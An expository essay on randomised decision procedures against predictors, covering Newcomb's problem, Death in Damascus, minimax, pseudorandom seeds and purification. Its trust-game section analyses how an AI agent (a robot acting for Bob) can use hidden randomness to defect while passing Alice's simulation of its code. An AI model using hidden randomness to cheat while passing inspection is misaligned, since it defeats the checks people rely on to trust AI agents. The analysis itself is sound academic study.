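# Randomised decision procedures when the environment cannot observe the agent's internal randomness

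## Policies, predictors and coins the environment cannot see

A randomised decision procedure assigns a probability to each action, then uses a coin, a die or some other random device to pick one. Game theorists have recommended such procedures since the 1920s for contests like rock-paper-scissors, where a player loses if the opponent can foresee their moves. Theorists of individual choice have mostly thought them pointless. In *Why Be Random?*, Icard (2019) cites the economist Robert Aumann, who doubted that serious people would make important decisions by tossing a coin.

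Whether an agent benefits from flipping a coin depends on its environment. A coin can help when something in the environment responds to how the agent decides but has no access to the result of the flip. Such randomness is called hidden, meaning that the environment can neither observe the result nor correlate with it before fixing its response.

### Actions, states and policies

Decision theorists describe a choice by a set of actions, a set of states and a utility u(a, s) for every pair of an action and a state. The states are the possible conditions of the world that affect how an action turns out, and the utility is a number that measures how good the result is for the agent. Zollman (2020), in *On the normative status of mixed strategies*, uses the example of a traveller choosing between two itineraries. The short one has a tight connection, which she will miss if her first flight is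 late. The long one is safe but slow, and she will regret booking it if the first flight is on time. Her actions are the two bookings, and the states are "delay" and "no delay".

A policy σ gives each action a probability σ(a), and these probabilities add up to 1. An agent who meets several situations needs one such set of probabilities for each. A policy is deterministic if every probability is 0 or 1, so "book the short trip" counts as a policy too. The draw is the result of the random device on one occasion, and it determines which action the agent takes. Game theorists call deterministic policies pure strategies and randomised policies mixed strategies.

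LaValle (2020), in *Randomized Strategies*, distinguishes defining a strategy from applying it. Anyone who knows a deterministic policy also knows the action, so the distinction matters only when the policy is randomised. It then matters a great deal whether a predictor is policy-reading, and knows the agent's probabilities but not the draw, or draw-reading, and knows which action the device will produce.

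An agent can be unsure what it will do without randomising. Zollman imagines a woman who cannot say what she will order for lunch tomorrow, only because she has not begun to think about it. She would have a randomised policy if she finished deliberating and chose to remain less certain of her order than she could have been.

### Newcomb's problem and Death in Damascus

The physicist William Newcomb devised the best-known story about a predictor, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. An agent may take either an opaque box alone or both that box and a transparent one that holds $1,000. Before the agent chooses, a reliable predictor puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicts that the agent will take only that box, and leaves it empty if it predicts that the agent will take both.

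| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

People disagree about what to do in Newcomb's problem, though they often find the choice easy. Gardner (1974), in *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*, printed Nozick's account of the first 148 letters from *Scientific American* readers. Eighty-nine writers would take one box, 37 would take both, and most of the rest thought the situation impossible or contradictory.

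Evidential decision theory (EDT) and causal decision theory (CDT) differ in which probabilities they use to calculate an act's expected utility, the average of its possible utilities weighted by their probabilities. EDT judges an act by how good the news of doing it would be, so it uses the probability of each state given the act. Against a predictor who is right 99% of the time, taking one box is worth $990,000 on average and taking both is worth $11,000. Taking one box has the higher average as long as the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time. CDT judges an act by what it would cause. The money is already in the box or it is not, and whatever the probability that it is there, taking both boxes brings $1,000 more. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes this as a contest between auspicious acts and efficacious ones. Taking one box is auspicious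 because it is a good sign of a million dollars, but it is not efficacious because it does nothing to produce the money.

Functional decision theory (FDT) and the related updateless decision theory (UDT) judge the output of the agent's decision procedure, or its whole policy, rather than a single act. In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Soares and Levinstein (2017) reason that an accurate predictor must be running something very like the agent's procedure. If the procedure had produced a different output, the prediction would have been different too, so an agent following FDT takes one box. Soares and Levinstein concede that a full statement of the theory needs an account of what would be true if a mathematical function had a different output, and that they do not have one.

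The other story is much older than the theory. In Gibbard and Harper's *Death in Damascus* (1978), a man meets Death in Damascus and learns that Death is coming for him tomorrow. He flees to Aleppo by night and finds Death at his door the next day. Death had been surprised to see him in Damascus because their appointment was in Aleppo. Gibbard and Harper turn the story into a decision problem by adding that Death works from an appointment book, compiled weeks ahead from highly reliable predictions, and that a person dies if and only if the book names the city he is in. Harper (1986) assigns numbers to the outcomes in *Mixed Strategies and Ratifiability in Causal Decision Theory*.

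| | Death goes to Damascus | Death goes to Aleppo |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in Damascus | −100 | 0 |
| Go to Aleppo | 0 | −100 |

A man who follows CDT cannot settle on either city. Once he is sure of staying in Damascus, he has excellent evidence that Death will be there, so Aleppo looks better; once he is set on Aleppo, the same reasoning favours Damascus. Under EDT, the two cities are equally bad. FDT doesn't help him escape either, at least when he can only choose between the two cities, because Death's destination depends on the output of his own decision procedure. In Soares and Levinstein's version, the journey costs a dollar, so the FDT agent stays at home to save it. If Death predicts perfectly, every deterministic policy yields −100.

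### The Bayesian argument that mixing never strictly helps

The usual case against coins comes from problems without predictors. The traveller's flight is late or punctual regardless of how she picks her itinerary. Write P(s) for the probability of state s. The expected utility of an action is then

EU(a) = Σ_s P(s) u(a, s),

and since an agent with policy σ takes action a with probability σ(a), the expected utility of the policy is

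EU(σ) = Σ_a σ(a) EU(a).

The numbers σ(a) are never negative and sum to 1, so EU(σ) is a weighted average of the values of the pure actions. An average cannot exceed its largest value, so some pure action does at least as well as the policy. The policy reaches the maximum only if every action it might produce is optimal.

Zollman gives the traveller a utility of 1 for a short trip without mishap and 0 for a missed flight, and sets the probability of delay at 0.2. He leaves the two long-trip utilities open. The figures below use 0.6 for a long trip on a punctual day and 0.9 for one on a day of delays.

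| | No delay (0.8) | Delay (0.2) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short trip | 1 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Long trip | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.66 |
| Fair coin between them | 0.8 | 0.45 | 0.73 |

Using a coin to choose the short trip with probability p has an expected value of 0.66 + 0.14p. This is greatest when p is 1, so the agent does best by always taking the short trip. If the probability of delay were 4/13, both trips would have the same expected value, and so would any random choice between them.

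Icard generalises the argument to any convex way of valuing policies, meaning one in which a mixture of two policies is never worth more than the corresponding average of their separate values. Under any such valuation, the best randomised policy is no better than the best deterministic one. Expected utility with fixed probabilities is a borderline case, because the mixture is worth exactly the average. Coins can therefore strictly help only under a valuation that is not convex. Even games give Icard's Bayesian no reason to randomise, because she turns whatever she knows about her opponent into probabilities for the opponent's moves. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, if she thinks rock is slightly more likely than paper or scissors, and those two are equally likely, then playing paper with certainty has a higher expected payoff than any randomised policy.

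Zollman argues more bluntly that if one option is better, an agent should choose it more often, and therefore always. He also connects mixing with the value of information. An agent who decides by coin toss arranges to know less about her own action than she could, and standard theory gives her no reason to do that. However, an agent who mixes only between equally good options can have no regrets when the coin lands, since she has moved from one option to another that she values just as much.

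The proof assumes that the coin is uncorrelated with the state. If the traveller's coin came up "short" on exactly the punctual days, it would be worth 0.98 to her, more than either booking, and Zollman rightly calls such a device magical. The proof also assumes that the state does not depend on which policy the agent picks. Icard states this assumption explicitly and discusses what happens without it. Suppose an opponent at rock-paper-scissors learns your probabilities before moving. If a win is worth 1 and a loss −1, any deterministic policy earns −1, while playing each move with probability one third earns 0 on average. Icard regards the benefit of randomising as trivial here, since the policy directly causes the state. He finds it less obvious what to say about an opponent who, like Death, observes nothing but is good at predicting.

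### Three kinds of environment

To compare policies when the environment may react to them, one needs a value that includes the reaction. The advance value of a policy is its expected utility judged before the draw, counting how the environment responds to that policy:

V(σ) = Σ_a σ(a) Σ_s P(s|σ) u(a, s).

Here P(s|σ) is the probability of state s given that the agent has policy σ. Multiplying it by σ(a) is valid only if the action and the state are independent given the policy, which is the mathematical meaning of hiding the draw. When the environment can respond to the draw, the probability of the state depends on the action the device selects, so P(s|a) has to replace P(s|σ).

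| The environment responds to | Probability of the state | Shape of V | Can a coin strictly help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | P(s) | linear | no |
| the policy | P(s\|σ) | possibly non-linear | sometimes |
| the draw | P(s\|a) | linear | no |

An environment that responds to nothing is the traveller's airport, and the Bayesian argument covers it as it stands.

The argument also covers an environment that responds to the draw. For each action a, the inner sum Σ_s P(s|a) u(a, s) is a fixed number that does not depend on σ. V is therefore again a weighted average of fixed numbers, so some pure action is at least as good as any mixture. An environment can respond to the draw without containing a predictor. For example, Zollman's cook wonders whether the soufflé has fallen, but opening the oven to look may make it fall. If she tosses a coin to decide whether to open it, the value of the toss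 is the average of the values of opening and not opening. If Death foresees the draw perfectly, each city has a value of −100, and so does every coin toss between them.

Randomising does not help the agent if the environment can predict the result, even when she cannot. Soares and Levinstein describe a pseudo-random coin in which the agent can find no pattern, but Death knows how it will land, so an agent who relies on it dies every time. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz raises the same possibility for a person so undecided that his choice is a matter of chance, if someone can predict how that chance process turns out. Zollman points out that randomising one's bluffs in poker does not help against an opponent who has spotted a "tell", a mannerism that reveals whether the current bet is a bluff.

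When the environment responds to the policy and the draw stays hidden, σ enters the formula twice, and V need not be a straight line. Harper assumes exactly this about Death, who can predict which mixture the man adopts but not how his chance device comes out. Let x be the man's probability of staying in Damascus. Harper's Death goes to whichever city is likelier, so the man is caught with probability x or 1 − x, whichever is larger, and

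V = −100 × max(x, 1 − x).

This is −100 when x is 0 or 1, −60 when x is 0.6, and −50 when x is 0.5. The values of the two deterministic policies average −100, which is below the fair coin's −50, so the valuation is not convex. The fair coin is strictly better than choosing either city for certain because it gives an even chance of survival instead of none.

Harper's Death is a minimising predictor, which reads the agent's policy and picks the response that is worst for the agent given the agent's probabilities. Other policy-reading predictors produce other curves. A majority predictor acts as if the agent will certainly take its most probable action. In this story it behaves like Harper's Death, except that it needs a tie-breaking rule at exactly one half. A sampling predictor runs the agent's policy with fresh random bits and acts on the result. The blog post *[Error]: Statistical Death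 in Damascus* introduces a figure who fits this description, an assistant to Death whose probabilities for the two cities always match the victim's. (Its author withdrew a calculation about CDT, which does not affect the definition.) Against that assistant V is −100 × (x² + (1 − x)²). The best policy is still the fair coin, and its value is still −50, but departing from it lowers the value less. At x = 0.6 the man gets −52, compared with −60 against Harper's Death.

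A response to the policy does not guarantee that coins help. Put a sampling predictor into Newcomb's problem and let q be the agent's probability of taking one box. The predictor fills the opaque box with probability q, and the agent collects its contents whichever action the draw produces, plus the extra $1,000 with probability 1 − q. The advance value in dollars is

V = 1,000,000q + 1,000(1 − q),

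a straight line whose highest point is the deterministic policy of taking one box. Nozick's own version of the story goes further, for in Gardner's column he stipulates that the predictor leaves the box empty if it foresees that the agent will decide by some random event. A coin then forfeits the million. The difference from Death in Damascus is that Newcomb's predictor rewards one particular action and does not try to avoid or match the agent, so the agent gains nothing from being hard to guess.

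The environment may also observe the policy directly and respond to it. In Zollman's example, an acquaintance offers the narrator a large cookie and a small one. He will think the narrator greedy for choosing the large cookie and absurdly modest for choosing the small one, but he approves of people who toss a coin. The narrator therefore makes a better impression by tossing a coin than by choosing either cookie outright. The narrator does not need to hide the result of the toss, because the acquaintance does not care what it is.

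In Death in Damascus, by contrast, randomising helps only because it keeps Death from foreseeing the man's choice, and Zollman uses this point against those who see such cases as a vindication of randomness. The man wants Death, not himself, to be uncertain about where he is going. If he could firmly resolve to go to Aleppo without Death foreseeing it, he would be just as happy. The objection seems correct, and it means that more things can serve as a coin. Zollman cites a 1949 poker model by Richard Bellman and David Blackwell in which a player bluffs on some ranges of losing cards and not on others. The player's rule involves no chance, but the opponent cannot see the card, so the card serves as a hidden random device.

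An agent who strictly prefers a coin to the actions it selects between loses the consistency that Zollman found in the classical theory, where the agent is indifferent to how the coin lands. This may be a drawback, and how serious it is depends on the predictor. If Death cannot foresee the toss or anything after it, a man whose coin selects Aleppo can go there contentedly. If Death can also foresee what the man will do after looking at the coin, the man will want to toss again, and the second toss will leave him no better off. For a follower of CDT, the timing of the prediction also matters. Before Death makes it, adopting a policy can influence it, and the agent can accept the policy's value as calculated in advance. Afterwards Death's destination is fixed, the probability of each state no longer varies with the policy, and by the Bayesian argument some city is at least as good as the coin.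 The questions are then which of the problems that predictors cause can be removed by a hidden coin, and whether an agent who chose the coin in advance can still have a reason to use it when the time comes to act.

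## How a hidden coin defeats an adversarial predictor

The simplest game against a hostile predictor has two closed boxes and one dollar. The agent is a deterministic computer program that may open one box and keep what is inside. Before the agent chooses, the predictor runs a copy of the program and puts the dollar in the box the copy doesn't open.

A deterministic agent always gets nothing, because the predictor's copy of it opens the same box and the predictor puts the dollar in the other one. An agent that chooses by tossing a fair hidden coin finds the dollar half the time, wherever the predictor puts it, and so wins 50 cents on average. If the agent opens the left box with probability x, its expected payoff in dollars is min(x, 1 − x) against a minimising predictor, which fills the box the agent is less likely to open, and 2x(1 − x) against a sampling predictor. Both formulas give 0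 for a deterministic agent and reach their maximum of 1/2 when the coin is fair.

### Diagonalisation

The predictor wins by diagonalisation, which here means working out what the agent's procedure outputs and doing the opposite. The name comes from Georg Cantor's proof that no list contains every infinite sequence of 0s and 1s. Cantor took the first digit of the first sequence, the second digit of the second, and so on down the diagonal, and changed each one. The resulting sequence differs from every sequence on the list. In the two-box game the argument has four steps.

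1. The agent's action is the output of its procedure in this situation.
2. The predictor runs the same procedure on the same input.
3. The predictor's result is therefore the agent's action.
4. The predictor puts the dollar in the other box.

These steps apply to any deterministic procedure, so a single predictor defeats all deterministic agents. A hidden coin blocks the inference from step 2 to step 3. A randomised procedure also takes random bits as input, and a predictor that runs it with different bits from the agent's may get a different result, so the predictor can be wrong half the time even if it knows the whole program.

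Step 2 also assumes that the predictor has enough computing power to finish simulating the agent. If the agent has much more computing power than the predictor, it can simulate the predictor instead, find out which box holds the dollar and open it. A deterministic agent can win this way, so the coin matters only to an agent that lacks this advantage.

### Matching pennies and the minimax theorem

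Game theorists usually study this conflict in the game of matching pennies. Ann and Bob each put down a penny, heads or tails up. Ann wins Bob's penny if the coins match, and Bob wins hers if they differ. The game is zero-sum, meaning one player's gain is the other's loss. The table gives Ann's winnings.

| | Bob plays heads | Bob plays tails |
|---|---|---|
| Ann plays heads | 1 | −1 |
| Ann plays tails | −1 | 1 |

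Suppose Ann plays heads with probability p and Bob knows p. If p is above one half, he plays tails and wins 2p − 1 on average. If p is below one half, he plays heads and wins 1 − 2p. Pavlovic, Seidel and Yahia (2015), in *Testing Randomness by Matching Pennies*, use this calculation to show that a player can avoid losing on average by choosing p = 1/2, the only value at which Bob gains nothing from knowing p.

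John von Neumann proved in 1928 that something similar holds in every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many actions. Let U(σ, τ) be the first player's expected winnings when the players use the policies σ and τ. The minimax theorem is the equation

max_σ min_τ U(σ, τ) = min_τ max_σ U(σ, τ).

On the left, the first player picks a policy and the opponent replies in the most damaging way. On the right, the opponent picks first. If both players must be deterministic, the two sides can differ. In matching pennies, the left side is then −1 and the right side is +1, because whoever picks second wins. If the players can randomise, both sides are 0. Game theorists call this common number the value of the game.

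The left side of the minimax theorem describes a predictor that minimises the agent's payoff. By the theorem, an agent in a zero-sum game loses nothing when such a predictor reads its probabilities, as long as the draw stays hidden. The agent can guarantee itself as much as it could if the predictor had to reveal a policy first.

This guarantee is only a minimum, and an agent that settles for it may miss chances to win more. If Bob always plays heads, Ann could win a penny every round, but she still earns 0 on average if she keeps flipping a fair coin. Zollman notes that ordinary decision theory gives no special weight to safety, so a player who adopts the minimax policy needs some reason to expect an opponent who can out-think them. His example is the poker professional Annie Duke, who knew that whenever she changed her play against Erik Seidel, he adapted faster. She switched to a strategy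 that minimised her maximum loss, and beat him. Zollman also warns that outside zero-sum games, maximising the guaranteed minimum can harm both sides.

### The adversarial offer

An agent that the predictor outguesses in the two-box game wins nothing, but it has not paid to play. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) presents a version in which a follower of CDT pays. A seller offers two boxes, B1 and B2, for $1 each, and a buyer may buy one or neither. Yesterday the seller put $3 in each box that she predicted he would not buy. Both believe her prediction is right with probability 0.75. In the basic version, the buyer has no random device that she cannot predict.

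Whichever box he buys contains the money with probability 0.25. The box is worth 75 cents on average, so he loses an average of 25 cents by buying it. Under EDT, he should therefore buy nothing.

A buyer who follows CDT cannot affect what is in the boxes, so he uses the probabilities he had before taking his own choice into account. Let p₁ and p₂ be his probabilities that the seller predicted B1 and B2, and p₀ his probability that she predicted no purchase. Each box is full unless she predicted he would buy it, so B1 is full with probability p₀ + p₂ and B2 with probability p₀ + p₁. These add up to 1 + p₀, so at least one of them is one half or more. He expects that box to be worth at least $1.50, which would give him a profit of at least 50 cents, so he buys it. Once he has paid, he takes his choice into account and agrees with the seller that the box is probably empty.

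The seller does not need to be nearly so accurate. If she is right with probability 1/2 + ε, she can put any amount between $2 and $2/(1 − 2ε) in the boxes instead of $3. For example, with 55% accuracy, $2.10 is enough. The buyer expects to gain at least 5 cents but loses 5.5 cents on average.

Oesterheld and Conitzer also turn the average loss into a certain one. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday she proposes to cancel the offer for 20 cents. The buyer knows that he will follow CDT on Tuesday and buy a box, and on Monday he expects that purchase to lose him 25 cents. He therefore pays the 20 cents, although he could have kept all his money by refusing both offers.

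The buyer now chooses between the boxes by flipping a fair coin whose outcome the seller cannot predict. The table shows his net gain in dollars.

| | She predicted B1 | She predicted B2 | She predicted no purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy B1 | −1 | 2 | 2 |
| Buy B2 | 2 | −1 | 2 |
| Buy nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Toss a fair coin for B1 or B2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 2 |

With the hidden coin, he earns at least 50 cents on average whatever she predicted, which is the profit the deterministic buyer wrongly expected. No policy guarantees more against a minimising predictor, but he can do better against a sampling predictor by sometimes buying nothing. If he buys each box with probability q and nothing with probability 1 − 2q, each box is full with probability 1 − q, and his advance value is 2q × (3(1 − q) − 1), or 4q − 6q². This is 50 cents at q = 1/2 and peaks at about 67 cents at q = 1/3.

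Oesterheld and Conitzer do not think that the coin rescues CDT. One reason is that CDT never strictly recommends tossing it, by the Bayesian argument. A buyer who breaks every tie alphabetically still follows CDT, and the seller will profit from him as before. If B1 always contains an extra cent, there may be no tie to break.

The other difficulty is that the seller may act against randomisers. She might fill neither box if she predicts that the buyer will toss a coin, much as Nozick's predictor withholds the million. A buyer who thinks both boxes are probably empty will buy neither and lose nothing, but the coin no longer earns him anything. Or she might watch him and empty both boxes if he pulls out a coin. Tossing it would then cause him to lose his dollar, so CDT forbids it, and he goes back to choosing a box deterministically and losing 25 cents on average.

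Neither objection changes the arithmetic of the hidden draw. The first is about whether a follower of CDT will use the coin, and the second is about a seller who responds to the use of a coin as well as to the choice of box. To beat this seller, the agent would also have to hide that he was randomising. Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that someone who assumes agents can always do this might as well declare Newcomb-like problems impossible. That seems fair, since a decision to consult a coin can be as predictable as any other.

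### What has to stay hidden

In the plain two-box game, the agent has to hide only the draw, and only until the predictor has placed the dollar. It can publish its program, its probabilities and the fact that it has a coin.

The agent must hide the result of the toss as well as the coin itself. If the agent tosses its coin on Monday and writes down the result, and the predictor reads the note before acting on Tuesday, the coin is useless. The same is true if the predictor can read the result from the agent's behaviour or body. A small leak does only limited damage. Suppose the predictor guesses the draw of a fair coin correctly with probability r. The two-box game is then worth 1 − r to the agent, and buying a box in the adversarial offer is worth 3(1 − r) − 1, or 2 − 3r. The buyer makes a profit on average as long as r is below two thirds, but at r = 0.75 he again loses an average of 25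 cents.

A scenario with a perfect predictor cannot also include an agent whose actions depend on a coin hidden from that predictor. If the predictor is always right about what the agent will do, either the agent is deterministic or the predictor has access to its random bits.

An agent can lose heavily if it wrongly believes its coin is hidden. In one game, the agent picks 0 or 1, gaining 3 if the predictor guessed the other number and losing 1 if the predictor guessed correctly. An agent that flips a fair coin and believes it is hidden expects to gain 1 per round. If the predictor can read the coin, the agent instead loses 1 every round until it revises its belief.

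When a predictor simulates the agent, its success depends on where the simulated agent gets its random bits. If the simulated copy tosses its own coin, the predictor learns only what the agent might do. But many programs compute their "random" numbers from a number stored in memory. A predictor that copies both the program and its memory also copies that number, so the simulated coin lands the same way the real one will.

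### Pseudorandom numbers

Such a program can still be unpredictable to an opponent who does not have the stored number, called the seed. A pseudorandom generator is a deterministic algorithm that stretches a short random seed into a long sequence that looks random. Whether this sequence can adequately replace a coin depends on how much computation the opponent can do.

Playing n rounds of matching pennies safely takes n random bits, one for each round. Budinich and Fortnow (2011) proved in *Repeated Matching Pennies with Limited Randomness* that if a player has fewer than n(1 − γ) bits, an opponent with unlimited computing power can win at least γ pennies per round on average, without using any randomness.

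Suppose there are 100 rounds and Bob has 80 bits. His rule can produce at most 2⁸⁰ different sequences of moves, and Ann, who knows the rule, lists them all. In each round she plays the move that comes next in most of the sequences still on her list, then crosses off those that Bob's move rules out. If the list is evenly split, she wins nothing on average but halves the list, and so learns one of his bits. If all the sequences have the same next move, she learns nothing but is sure to win a penny. In between, her expected winnings in pennies and the number of bits she expects to learn add up to at least 1. Bob has only 80 bits for her to learn, so over 100 rounds she expects to win at least 20 pennies.

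No real opponent could carry out this plan, because the list is far too long. Budinich and Fortnow therefore consider players whose computing time grows at most polynomially with the number of rounds, n. If one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to invert, both players can use pseudorandom generators with a seed of n^δ bits, for any δ above 0, once n is large enough (√n bits, for example). Neither player can then gain more than a negligible amount by switching to another strategy. The proof uses the fact that an opponent who regularly beat the generator would provide a test for telling its output from true coin tosses, and a good generator passes every such test that runs in polynomial time.

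Conversely, if one-way functions do not exist, neither do good pseudorandom generators. A theorem of the computer scientist Andrew Yao then implies that some efficient procedure will guess the next move better than chance.

*When Can Limited Randomness Be Used in Repeated Games?* (Hubáček, Naor and Ullman, 2015) extended these results from matching pennies to all two-player zero-sum games in which the players need to randomise. Against computationally unlimited opponents, the number of random bits must grow in proportion to the number of rounds. If one-way functions do not exist, the same holds against efficient opponents, who can gradually reconstruct the seed from past moves and then treat the player as deterministic. Hubáček and colleagues called the existence of one-way functions the major open problem of cryptography.

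They also found that some repeated games have an equilibrium in which the total number of random bits does not grow with the number of rounds. This holds if, for each player, the single game has an equilibrium that gives that player more than the lowest payoff the others could force on them. The threat of losing this extra payoff deters players from deviating, so they don't need to randomise in every round. Players in a zero-sum game have no such extra payoff to lose.

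A pseudo-random generator needs a hidden seed to produce hidden randomness. Without one, the agent is deterministic and the two-box predictor beats it, just as Death beats someone who relies on a pseudo-random coin in Soares and Levinstein's story.

Pavlovic and colleagues define randomness by what an opponent can detect. Suppose Bob's first forty moves alternate strictly between 0 and 1. Ann can detect the pattern because a very short program generates it. She cannot detect it from probability alone, because a fair coin produces every sequence of forty moves with the same probability, 2⁻⁴⁰. Simple statistical tests miss many such patterns. For example, if Bob writes the numbers 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on in binary, one after another, every block of digits appears in the long run as often as it would in coin tosses, yet anyone who spots the rule can predict him perfectly. On this definition, a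 sequence is random relative to the tests an opponent can run, so Bob needs a more random sequence against a more powerful opponent.

People who try to be random without a device usually fail this test. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online program that, by October 2020, had played about 2.2 million rounds of rock-paper-scissors against people and had won 61% more often than it lost. *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) raises the question for AI systems that make strategic choices for someone. It separates finding the right probabilities from producing choices that follow them. The paper tests language models on a version of matching pennies in which raising one player's prize should change only the other player's probabilities. If models persistently respond to their own prize instead, an opponent could learn from playing one copy how to beat the others.

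### Private information as a coin

An agent may not need a random device if it knows something its opponent does not. *Equilibria in Multiplayer Graph Games* (2026) interprets a random choice between two actions this way, as one where the other players cannot know which action is coming or which is more likely.

The poker model mentioned earlier, in which a hidden card serves as the coin, gives a numerical example. *Some Two-Person Games Involving Bluffing* (Bellman and Blackwell, 1949) analyses games in which the cards are numbers between 0 and 1. In Zollman's simplified version, both players see the responder's card, y, but only the bettor sees the bettor's card, x, with all values of x equally likely. Each player puts in $1. The bettor may then bet $2 or check, and the responder may match a bet or fold. If nobody folds, the higher card wins the pot.

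The bettor should always bet with the higher card and sometimes bluff with the lower one. If y, the probability of being dealt the lower card, is at least 1/3, the bettor should bluff with that card with probability (1 − y)/(2y). When y is 0.6, for example, the bettor bluffs with the lower card one third of the time, so one bet in three is a bluff. Compared with folding, matching a bet gains the responder $4 if it is a bluff and loses $2 if it is not, so the responder does equally well on average by matching or folding.

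The bettor can toss a suitably biased coin to decide when to bluff. But a deterministic rule works equally well: bluff if x is below 0.2, check if x is between 0.2 and 0.6, and bet if x is higher. The bluffing range is one third as long as the losing range. Any other set of losing cards with the same total length would work too, because every losing card loses by the same amount.

The economist John Harsanyi showed that very small private differences can replace a hidden coin in most games. For example, Ann and Bob might each get a tiny bonus or penalty for playing heads in matching pennies, with each knowing only their own. Each can then follow a deterministic rule based on the size of that bonus or penalty, and neither can be sure what the other will do. As the bonuses and penalties shrink towards zero, the probability that each player chooses heads approaches one half, as with fair coins.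 Game theorists call this purification, because it replaces randomised policies with deterministic ones.

Private information, like a coin, works only if the opponent cannot see it. The bettor's rule fails if the responder glimpses the card. Writers on poker strategy recommend tying decisions to many things at once, such as how much money the opponent has and how long the player has been at the table. The opponent can see most of these, so the method protects the player only while the opponent does not know which ones matter, whereas a hidden card protects the player even if the rule is public.

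### Simulation and the trust game

In all these games the agent gains from being hard to predict, but a hidden coin can do harm when the agent wants the other side to trust it. Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues (2024) study this in *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation*, using a story in which Bob sends a robot to act for him and Alice can pay to simulate the robot before she acts. They have AI agents in mind, since another party may be able to inspect an AI agent's code or run a copy of it. Pure-strategy simulation reveals the action the robot will take, which makes Alice a draw-reading predictor. Mixed-strategy simulation reveals only the robot's probabilities, which makes her a policy-reading one.

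In rock-paper-scissors, suppose Bob sends a robot that picks each move with probability one third. If Alice can simulate the robot's pure strategy, she wins every time, but if she can only simulate its mixed strategy, she learns nothing useful. If Bob instead makes the random choice himself and sends a robot that always plays the chosen move, the overall probabilities are the same, but either kind of simulation reveals the move. The random choice therefore only protects Bob if the robot makes it after Alice has run her simulation.

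In the trust game, Bob's robot asks Alice to lend it $100,000 for an investment that will make $40,000. She can trust it or walk out. If she trusts it, the robot can cooperate and split the profit, or defect and keep her money. Payoffs are in thousands of dollars, with Alice's first.

| | Robot cooperates | Robot defects |
|---|---|---|
| Alice trusts | 20, 20 | −100, 100 |
| Alice walks out | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

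Without simulation the robot will defect, so Alice walks out and both get nothing. Pure-strategy simulation leaves both better off. If a simulation costs $2,000, there is an equilibrium in which Bob's robot defects 2% of the time, while Alice simulates it 80% of the time and trusts it blindly otherwise. Alice gets $17,600 on average and Bob gets $20,000.

This cooperation collapses with mixed-strategy simulation. Suppose Bob plans to send a robot that always cooperates. He would do better with one that cooperates 99% of the time, because Alice is unlikely to walk out over a 1% risk. If the robot cooperates with probability c, trusting it is worth 20c − 100(1 − c), or 120c − 100, to Alice. She needs c to be at least 102/120, or 85%, to earn back the cost of simulating. But she has already paid that cost by the time she decides whether to trust, so she will trust any robot for which 120c −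 100 is not negative. Bob can therefore lower c to 100/120, or about 83.3%.

At that rate Alice's expected gain from trusting is zero, so she cannot recover the $2,000 and has no reason to simulate. If she doesn't simulate, Bob's best robot is one that always defects, so she walks out. Bob ends up with nothing because his robot's draw is hidden. If Alice could see it, he could expect $20,000.

Kovařík and colleagues prove a general version of this failure. Suppose that the robot sees Alice's move before it acts, and that it never picks a response when another would make both players better off. Then mixed-strategy simulation never creates an equilibrium in which both do better than in every equilibrium of the original game. Bob can program the robot to treat Alice harshly after every move except the one he wants, and to give her no more after that move than she could have guaranteed herself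 anyway. She then gains nothing by paying for a simulation. The theorem covers the trust game because the robot's choice matters only if Alice has trusted it.

The result changes if Alice can trust the robot partially and the robot cannot tell how far she trusts it. Suppose that partial trust gives each player 10 if the robot cooperates, and gives Alice −25 and Bob 25 if it defects. Alice now prefers full trust only if 120c − 100 is at least 35c − 25, so c must be at least 75/85, or about 88.2%. Bob does not want to set c lower, because Alice would switch to partial trust and he would earn less. At 88.2%, Alice expects about $5,900 from trusting the robot, enough to pay for the simulation.

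In the resulting equilibrium, Bob usually sends the 88.2% robot but occasionally sends one that always defects. Alice sometimes simulates and sometimes gives partial trust without simulating. With a simulation cost of $2,000, Bob sends the defecting robot 8% of the time and Alice simulates about 31% of the time.

| Game | Alice's average payoff | Bob's average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Trust game, no simulation | $0 | $0 |
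| Trust game, pure-strategy simulation | $17,600 | $20,000 |
| Trust game, mixed-strategy simulation | $0 | $0 |
| Partial-trust game, mixed-strategy simulation | about $3,400 | about $17,200 |

Kovařík and colleagues prove that mixed-strategy simulation helps in a class of games with several levels of trust, as long as Bob gains enough from full trust and some intermediate level offers Alice a better ratio of benefit to risk. They also prove that it can help when the players must first coordinate on one of several trust games and each prefers a different one. This second result requires Bob to do badly enough when Alice walks out.

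In some games, mixed-strategy simulation helps both players and pure-strategy simulation does not. Suppose that after cooperating with Alice, Bob has to keep his profits in a password-protected account. If Alice can foresee his random draws, she can foresee the password and empty the account, so he refuses to deal with her. If she can see only his probabilities, a randomly generated password is safe. Hidden randomness lets Bob's robot cheat in the trust game, but in this game it makes cooperation possible.

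Kovařík and colleagues prove that deciding whether simulation helps in an arbitrary game is NP-hard, which means that it is at least as hard as many problems that nobody knows how to solve efficiently. They leave for future work the case in which Alice runs the robot several times and sees only samples of its behaviour, as a sampling predictor would.

Their calculations also assume that Alice trusts the robot when its cooperation rate is exactly 100/120, where she is indifferent between trusting it and walking out. If she walked out instead, Bob would need a rate above 100/120. For any such rate, a slightly lower one would still win her trust and earn him more, so he would have no best rate.

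## When a best randomised policy exists

If Alice walks out of the trust game whenever she is indifferent, Bob has no best cooperation rate for his robot. His expected payoff has a least upper bound of about $33,300, which he can approach as closely as he likes but never reach.

### Compactness and upper semicontinuity

A best policy always exists if the set of available policies is compact and advance value is upper semicontinuous.

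A set of policies is compact if every infinite sequence of policies from it has a subsequence that converges to a policy in the set. When there are finitely many actions, a policy is a finite list of probabilities, and a set of such lists is compact if it includes every list that its members approach. The set of all policies is compact, but the set of policies that give a particular action a probability below 1/2 is not, because its members can approach a policy that gives that action probability 1/2, which is outside the set.

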